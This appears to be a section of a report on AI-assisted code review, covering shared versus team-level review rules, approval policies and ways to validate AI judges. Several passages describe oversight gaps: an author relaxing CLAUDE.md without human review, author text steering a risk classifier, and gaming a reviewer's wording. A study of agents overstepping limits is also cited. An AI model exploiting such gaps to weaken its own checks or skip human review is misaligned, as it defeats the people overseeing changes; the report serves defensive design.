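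The software developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, looked for such blind spots in five weeks of logs. In 51 cases, a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real, and in 29 at least one of those bugs was serious. One serious bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

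paddo calls the numbers a signal rather than a benchmark. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. The figures also don't include a second review by Claude, which might have caught some of the same bugs.

This is an argument for using different models, which an organisation can do under a single standard. The hospital group could have two models check every change against one rule about access records. But if the rule omits something, adding more models won't reliably make up for it, and only a team with a different rule is likely to notice the omission. Local rules also let an organisation try an idea in one team before imposing it on 40.

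### What belongs in a shared minimum

A compromise is to keep a short set of rules for everyone and let each team add its own. The next table sorts some possible rules for the hospital group.

| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record who opens a patient's results | Shared minimum | Patients bear the harm, whichever team causes it |
| Never put passwords in the code | Shared minimum | One leak can expose other teams' systems |
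| Someone other than the author approves payment changes | Shared minimum | An author shouldn't be the only check on money |
| Every new function needs a test | Local | Worthwhile for billing, wasteful for a prototype |
| Comments in British spelling | Local | Other choices would also work |

A rule belongs in the minimum if breaking it harms people outside the team, because the team then has too little reason to be careful. The rule should also be precise enough for different reviewers to apply it the same way, and the study of OpenAI's document shows that this is harder than it looks.

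The minimum has to produce very few false alarms because it applies to every team. At Anthropic's September peak of about 30,000 merged changes a day, a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of them would cause 300 false alarms a day. A long minimum would also bury the important risks, as a single checklist does.

Some things are easier to check centrally, before anyone writes code. Anthropic began with a tool that read a project's design document, compared it with a public catalogue of attackers' methods and suggested precautions. The company later connected the tool to its organisation-wide policies, past decisions and information about related systems. Each project's review therefore draws on what other teams have already decided, which makes contradictory decisions less likely.

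### What wins in a conflict

A shared minimum works only if local rules can make it stricter but never more lenient. When rules set different numbers, the larger one should apply. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a product, in public beta since November, that works this way. A file in the repository sets how many people must approve changes to each folder and whether Claude may approve them too. When several rules match a change, the strictest applies. If billing code needs approval from two people and test data needs approval from one, a change that touches both needs approval from two.

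In OpenAI's coding agent, an organisation's central review policy takes precedence over any local one, according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026). This prevents a developer from weakening the organisation's rules. But if the central policy replaces the local one completely, it could also remove a stricter local rule. A team should find out whether its tool does this before relying on its own additions.

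A reviewer can't apply the strictest rule when two rules require opposite things. Suppose the hospital group requires every access record in the log to identify the patient, while one team bans anything in its logs that identifies a patient. Both rules protect privacy, but the team's code can't satisfy both. The reviewer shouldn't choose between them by itself. The group needs a named person to settle the question and rewrite one of the rules, for example by allowing patient numbers in a separate, restricted log.

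The same principle can apply to a model's judgement of risk. According to the consultancy VirtusLab, the software company Miro rates the risk of each change twice, once by fixed rules about the files the change touches and once by an AI review. Miro then uses the higher rating, so the AI review can raise the rating set by the rules but can't lower it.

### Who may edit the rules, and for how long

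The shared minimum needs owners who don't answer to any one team, such as the security staff and, at a hospital, someone responsible for patients' interests. Tools differ in whether they support this. With Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch can turn the check on there, and an owner of the organisation's account can turn it off everywhere. GitLab comes much closer to a shared minimum, because an organisation can set one approval policy for a whole group of projects, and that policy can stop people from approving their own changes.

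Authors must not be able to change the rules used to judge their own work, because lowering the standard would then be the easiest way to pass. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, as Anthropic's hosted reviewer does with REVIEW.md. An author could still weaken a rule in one pull request and benefit in the next, so someone else needs to approve edits to the rules.

*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) identifies a gap of this sort. The product always asks for human review when a change touches its policy files or the main REVIEW.md, but not when it touches CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which also guide AI agents. Under the more permissive of Anthropic's sample policies, a change that passes Claude's review needs only one person's approval, and the author's counts. An author could therefore relax the instructions in CLAUDE.md without anyone else looking at the change.

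As a sensible precaution, the `/ship` command in Claude Code, which opens a pull request and follows it up, does not commit changes to CLAUDE.md, REVIEW.md or the folders that hold an agent's settings (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). A developer must commit those changes by hand.

Authors can also influence a reviewer without changing any rule. Some conditions in Claude Approvals depend on a classifier, a model that answers a question such as how risky a change is. Anthropic warns that text written by the author can steer the answer. Mawer's remedy is to let a classifier add human reviewers but never remove them. Calling in the security team unnecessarily wastes some time, but a risky change wrongly classified as routine may get no human review.

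The disadvantage is that people then have to approve every harmless change too, and the main reason to use a classifier is to save that time. A reasonable compromise is to let the classifier waive human approval only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and to use fixed rules everywhere else.

Teams will sometimes need exceptions. A hospital might have to release an urgent repair before anyone can add the access record. In Weekly Digest's *Agentic codeowners*, the company allows merges outside its normal process in such cases but requires a short reason, so that it can check later what happened. Tyrum's *Policy overrides (approve-always)*, the manual of a small software project, distinguishes approving a single request from creating a lasting exception, which covers only matching requests and ends when someone revokes it or it expires.

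Exceptions should expire because nobody has much reason to remove old ones. If 40 teams each get two exceptions a year and none expire, 240 are in force after three years, and the shared minimum is mostly unenforced. If each expires after 90 days, about 20 are in force at any time, few enough for one person to read. Each exception should state the rule, the files, the reason, who agreed to it and the end date. The team should get a reminder before that date, or the rule may suddenly block a release.

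An organisation should also make sure its checks work before it enforces them. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* recommends getting a new project's security scans to run consistently first. Otherwise the policy can block changes because a scan is missing rather than because a scan found a fault.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its changes

The Claude Code team's process has a fixed minimum and a variable part, although it covers one team's products rather than a whole company's. As Wang describes it, Claude first runs the tests and other automatic checks, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the work that led to it. After the author opens a pull request, every change gets two separate AI reviews, one for bugs and one for security. In the bug review, agents vote on each finding. A failed test or an open finding from either review blocks the merge.

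Only the number of required human approvals varies, from zero to two, depending on a classifier's estimate of the risk. According to paddo, the changes that always need a person's approval include those to billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control the tests, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team aims for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author.

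When teams set their own standards, keeping the security review separate means a team could tell its bug reviewer to ignore minor problems in a prototype without making the security reviewer more lenient. The separation gives less protection against shared errors, because Claude does both reviews and the voting.

The team has also had to limit the number of review rounds. paddo reports that one change went through more than 50 overnight, and that the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. The team tests changes to the reviewer, including edits to its standard, on past incidents and drops any that don't raise its score.

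Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share later reversed fell by over 40%. The number of reversals may still have risen. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

Because this is a before-and-after comparison, the result may have causes other than the reviews, tests and gradual releases. The models may have improved over the summer, and a larger share of the changes may have been small and safe. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reversing the change that introduced it, so doing so more often would lower the share of changes reversed even if the code were no better.

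The figures can't show whether a shared minimum works better than separate standards, because no comparable team went without the minimum. A company with 40 teams could test this by introducing the minimum in 20, chosen at random, and having the same people count serious incidents in all 40 for six months.

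## How can a team check that the reviewer applies the standard it was given?

Suppose the hospital group puts its rule about access records into every team's REVIEW.md, and the reviewer cites the rule several times in the first month. Those citations don't show how many breaches the reviewer missed, or whether it reads the rule as the group meant it. Five checks can help, though each misses different problems.

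| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the reviewer with cases labeled by the rule's owner | Whether it reads the rule as the owner does | How it handles work unlike those cases |
| Plant known faults | How many of them it catches | How it does on faults that arise naturally |
| Review the same work under changed personas or wording | Whether verdicts follow the standard or its phrasing | Whether a stable verdict is right |
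| Run two teams' reviewers on each other's work | Whether pass rates differ because of the reviewers or the work | Which team's standard is better |
| Trace later fixes and reversals | Which faults people found after the work passed | Harm that nobody noticed |

### Cases labeled by the rule's owner

The owner of the access rule, who might be the person responsible for patients' interests, reads a set of past changes and marks the breaches without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. The team then compares the owner's marks with those verdicts.

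A reviewer can have the owner's criteria in its instructions and still apply them badly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study of an exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. Although a judge model had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

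If 3% of changes break the rule, a random sample of 60 will include only about two breaches, too few to test the reviewer, so the owner should add known breaches. Even with 20 breaches, a reviewer that catches 18 could have a true catch rate between about 70% and 97%.

### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers that both pass nearly everything will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which they agree and P<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance, then

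kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here are two invented reviewers that each pass 90 of 100 changes.

| | B passes | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 85 | 5 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 changes, so P<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. By chance, both would pass a change 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. The figure is low because B fails only half of the changes that A fails. If each reviewer passed half the work and they still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

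The gap is large in practice too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a common test of chatbot answers. For every model, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. One judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when faults are very rare. If two reviewers each fail 2 changes in 100 but never the same one, they agree on 96% of the changes but have a kappa of about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports this effect. Gemini-3-Flash's kappa against human labels was 0.85 on one kind of violation but about −0.01 and −0.02 on two others that hardly ever occurred.

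*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a judge when the right answers are known, because kappa measures how consistent two raters are, not whether one of them is right. It recommends balanced accuracy, the same average of two shares that exposed the critical and permissive personas in the conference experiment. If A in the table is the rule's owner, B catches 50% of the breaches and passes 94% of the sound changes, an average of 72%. The two separate figures are more useful than kappa or the average because they show what kind of mistake to expect.

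It also helps to calculate agreement for each rule, because a good average could hide a rule that the reviewer hardly applies. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was between 0.56 and 0.75, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

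### When the standard belongs to hundreds of patients

No single person can label cases on behalf of all the patients who use a booking page. Personas can rate every case cheaply but may misrepresent those patients, and the people who volunteer to rate cases are seldom typical of them. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct many persona ratings with a smaller number of human ones.

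Their method first trains a model to predict a person's rating from that person's characteristics, the content and the persona's rating. It averages these predictions over the group of interest. It then looks at the cases that people did rate, measures how far the predictions were off, and adds a correction:

estimate = average prediction for the patients + average of [weight × (human rating − prediction)] for the volunteers

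The weight is larger for kinds of people and content that are rare among the human ratings, and for raters who often drop out before finishing. Suppose, using invented figures, that patients rate a page's clarity from 1 to 4 and all the volunteers finish.

| | Over 60 | 60 or under |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients | 60% | 40% |
| Share of volunteers | 20% | 80% |
| Average human rating | 2.0 | 3.0 |
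| Average prediction | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Weight | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 | 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 |

The true average for the patients is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 2.4. The volunteers' plain average is 2.8 because too few of them are old. The average prediction for the patients is 2.92, and the correction is 0.2 × 3 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.52, which brings it down to 2.4.

A "doubly robust" estimate is reliable if either the weights or the predictions are good. If the weights are correct, as they are here, the correction removes the errors in the predictions. Bad weights do no harm if the predictions are correct, because there is no error left to weight. Strictly, the theorem requires the product of the errors in the weights and the predictions to shrink quickly enough as the data grow, so the estimate is also reliable when both are fairly good.

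The method works only if volunteers and patients with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content alike. Every kind of patient and content must have some chance of appearing among the human ratings, and every kind of rater must have some chance of finishing. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, dropping out must be unrelated to the rating a person would have given. If patients who find the page confusing tend to give up on the survey, and nothing recorded about them predicts this, the estimate will be too favourable.

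Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three sets of partly or wholly simulated data. Their 95% intervals, which should contain the true average 95% of the time, did so 100%, 93% and 86% of the time. Intervals from persona ratings alone never contained it. The 86% came from the set with real human ratings, so a hospital should treat the interval as somewhat too narrow. The method estimates only a group average, so the hospital can use it to learn that its reviewer is too lenient about confusing pages overall, but not to decide which page to block.

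### Planted faults

A team can plant known faults in sound work and count how many the reviewer reports. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, which was very basic, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30.

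Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One paper had lost its statements about preregistration and having reported every measure, and no system flagged their absence. A missing access record is also an omission, so the hospital group should test its rule by deleting the record from perhaps 20 sound pages. It should mix in 20 untouched pages to see whether the reviewer flags those too.

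Planting errors in papers can quickly expose a reviewer that only looks competent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Two freely downloadable reviewers tuned for machine learning caught less than 3% of the errors even in machine-learning papers, while the best systems caught 84% of one class of error in those papers.

A team can learn little about false alarms from planted faults. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't concern a planted fault were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers its team had helped to write, and measured false alarms separately by reading all 316 possible mistakes that its tool had flagged in 60 published papers. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and Litvak notes that nobody knows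 how common each type of error is in real papers. A software team can partly avoid this problem by putting back bugs that it once fixed.

### The same work under different instructions

A reviewer should change its verdict when the standard changes and keep it when only the wording does. GPT-5.6 Sol did both in the test with strict and lenient policies, but weaker judges may not. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers, so that an answer that had met a criterion should now fail it. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. When they kept the criterion and reversed the answer instead, it changed its verdict in 37.7% of cases. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old, and another small model wrote the reversals, so current reviewers probably do much better.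 A team can easily run the same test on its own reviewer. If the hospital tells its reviewer that pages must *not* record access and the reviewer still complains about missing records, it is following its training instead of the rule.

Even the numbers on a scale can affect the scores a judge gives. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of scales while keeping the description of each level, then converted the scores back. The converted scores matched the originals no better than a repeat run with the original numbering would have, in all 35 combinations of judge and test. The paper concludes that judges respond to the numbers as well as to the descriptions.

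*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) reported that verdicts also shift when a rubric goes from five points to seven. Judges scored how well replies suited a given character, such as a very agreeable person, and the researchers measured how often a judge scored the in-character reply above one that was out of character. For several judges and datasets, this measure changed noticeably with the length of the scale. It also varied with the model and the randomness in its answers. Stretching the scale can't by itself explain the change, because the measure depends on the order of the scores. However, ties counted as half a success, so a finer scale may have altered the results partly by breaking ties.

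Judging a character is very different from reviewing code, but any team that uses a pass mark faces a related problem when it changes its rating scale. A pass mark of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the reviewer gives only whole-number scores, the team has to choose 5 or 6, and either one changes its threshold.

### Swapping reviewers between teams

In the invented example of two hospital teams, Team A passed 93% of its changes and Team B only 86%, although Team A's work was worse. If each team runs its reviewer on the other's changes as well, and the reviewers are as accurate there as at home, the pass rates are:

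| | Team A's reviewer | Team B's reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team A's work | 93% | 82% |
| Team B's work | 96% | 86% |

Both reviewers pass more of Team B's work, which suggests that team's work is better. Team A's reviewer is more lenient, since its pass rate is 10 or 11 points higher than that of Team B's reviewer on either team's work.

Somebody then has to read the cases where the reviewers disagree. Some disagreements will come from a house style that only one team uses, some from different thresholds, and some from mistakes. The cases where the reviewers agree need a spot check too, because models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five cases in which all five of its judges gave the top grade for coherence to an answer whose human label was one level lower.

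### Fixes, reversals and surviving code

A team can test the reviewer's verdicts by tracing later fixes, as Huston did for issues that reviewers had let through. This is much better at finding misses than false alarms, because a blocked change never reaches users and so has no later history. Where breaking a rule would do little harm, a team could have the reviewer warn instead of block in a random tenth of cases and see whether those changes cause problems.

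Outcomes can also train a reviewer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used 38,241 conversations between developers and a coding agent. They divided these into about 152,000 segments, each of which began with a request and ended when the agent declared the work finished. For 6% of the segments, they knew whether the team had merged the pull request. For 4%, they could calculate code survival:

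survival = the agent's lines still present in the merged change ÷ all the lines it wrote in that segment

Survival stops at the merge, so a line that somebody deletes a week later still counts as a survivor.

Because outcomes were scarce, Wang and colleagues had another model label every segment for 24 features, mostly signs of trouble such as skipped tests or a frustrated user. The critic learned to predict these features along with the outcome. They measured how often the critic ranked a successful segment above an unsuccessful one, where guessing would score 0.50. Critics trained only on standard programming tests scored 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival. Critics trained on real outcomes and the 24 features scored 0.58 for merges and up to 0.69 for survival.

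Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better signal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics trained without the 24 features scored 0.64 for predicting merges and 0.65 for predicting survival, and scores on different prediction tasks aren't directly comparable. Both critics were still useful. On programming problems that an agent solved only some of the time, the survival critic picked a working solution from eight attempts 73.8% of the time and the merge critic 72.1%, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

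A critic like this learns from events instead of rules, but some of those events still depend on a team's standard. A crash is a fault in any team, and developers who keep code have more at stake than people who rate it for a study, but those developers still decide what to merge by their own standard. If the lenient hospital team merges a results page that has no access record, the critic learns that the page was a success. Checking whether the code survives doesn't correct this, because nobody removed any lines. Even if a strict team adds the missing record by hand, the agent's own lines can all survive.

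Training on merges therefore gives the reviewer the average standard of the people who merge code in the data, and patients are not among them. A hospital could use complaints or missed appointments as outcomes instead, but somebody would then have to decide which complaints count and how much. Wang and colleagues use survival as a training signal, not as proof that code is correct, and warn that a critic may not suit a different group of users.

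### People change their standard as they grade

The owner's labels can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were. Some added criteria when they met unexpected kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two people who had required every name to be a proper noun decided, after seeing the outputs, that it was enough if most were. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

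They doubted that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), published six months later, reported the same behavior and asked whether people were improving their criteria or just fitting them to the examples they happened to see.

To test a revised rule, a team can write it down and have the owner apply both the old and new versions to 20 new cases. If the revision helps only with the examples that prompted it, it probably isn't an improvement. The team can also include a few cases the owner has already labeled, without identifying them. If the owner contradicts one in ten of their earlier labels, they can't expect the reviewer to agree with them more than nine times in ten. Once the owner adopts a new version, someone has to relabel the old cases, or the team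 will mark the reviewer wrong for following the current rule.

Some drift lowers the standard. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may be reasonable for names in tweets, but the hospital shouldn't relax its access rule because an AI agent keeps failing to follow it.

### Authors learn what the reviewer flags

Authors who get comments from the same reviewer every day learn what it objects to. This can help them fix the underlying faults, but it also makes it easier to satisfy the wording of a standard without fixing anything. For example, a developer could log each access to a patient's records under an account that the whole ward shares. Each access would be recorded, but the patient still couldn't find out who had looked.

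*PReMISE* (2026) tests rubrics for this weakness. An attacker that can read the rubric tries to produce answers that score well. An answer counts against the rubric only if a further check confirms that the answer defeats the criterion's purpose.

It isn't clear how fast authors learn to do this by accident. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) put research proposals through six rounds of revision aimed at one judge. They found no clear gain over ordinary revision, though with 20 pairs they couldn't rule out a small one. Each round also started with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent that keeps notes on what passed might learn more.

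A rising pass rate is a warning sign if the share of released work that needs a fix stays the same. Authors need to see the rules, but the team should keep its labeled test cases hidden from them and their agents. The team should also have a person read a random sample of the work that passes.

### When to test again

A new model is the most urgent reason to retest the reviewer. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave ICLR 2027 submissions to successive models with the same prompt. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured acceptance for 62% and Opus 5.5 for 10%, and Opus 4.6 also favoured accepting every paper that Opus 5.5 did. On a smaller sample, telling both models that about 30% of papers are accepted still left their acceptance rates 79 percentage points apart.

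The two versions still ranked the 57 papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of the difference was in the text of their critiques. When a third model scored the critiques with all scores and recommendations removed, it favoured acceptance 35 percentage points less often for those by Opus 5.5. A conference's pass mark tuned for the old version would be useless for the new one, although the ranking might still help.

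Upgrading a judge's model can make it more lenient or stricter. Of the three upgrades that Zhang and Yang studied most closely, one made the judge more lenient and one may have made it slightly stricter. After the third, to Mistral-Small 3.2, the judge wrote specific comments on each research proposal and then gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) likewise found that updates to essay-scoring models shifted severity in different directions, even within one company's products.

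Zhang and Yang suggest running the new model on a few dozen fixed cases, about 200 calls in all, and acting on what has changed:

| What has changed | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Most work now gets the same score | Don't use the new model |
| Pieces of work have swapped places in the ranking | Score everything again, or keep the old model |
| Scores have moved up or down but the order is the same | Adjust the pass mark using the fixed cases |

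They set the cut-offs for these diagnoses after seeing some of their data, so a team should treat a borderline result as a reason to test more cases.

A vendor can also change a hosted reviewer without telling anyone, so when scores change, nobody knows whether the reviewer or the work is responsible. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. If the team reruns its fixed cases and gets different verdicts, the reviewer has changed, but if the verdicts are the same, the difference is probably in the new work.

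A team that adds a new rule should also retest the old ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria it considers at the same time, even when the answer being judged stays the same. For example, after adding a rule about British spelling, the team should check that the reviewer still catches missing access records.

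The last reason to test the reviewer again is that it will be used on a new kind of work. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly every research proposal the same score, but it could tell good code from bad when Zhang and Yang had it review code. A hospital team that had tested it only on code would not have known about this problem before using it on research proposals.
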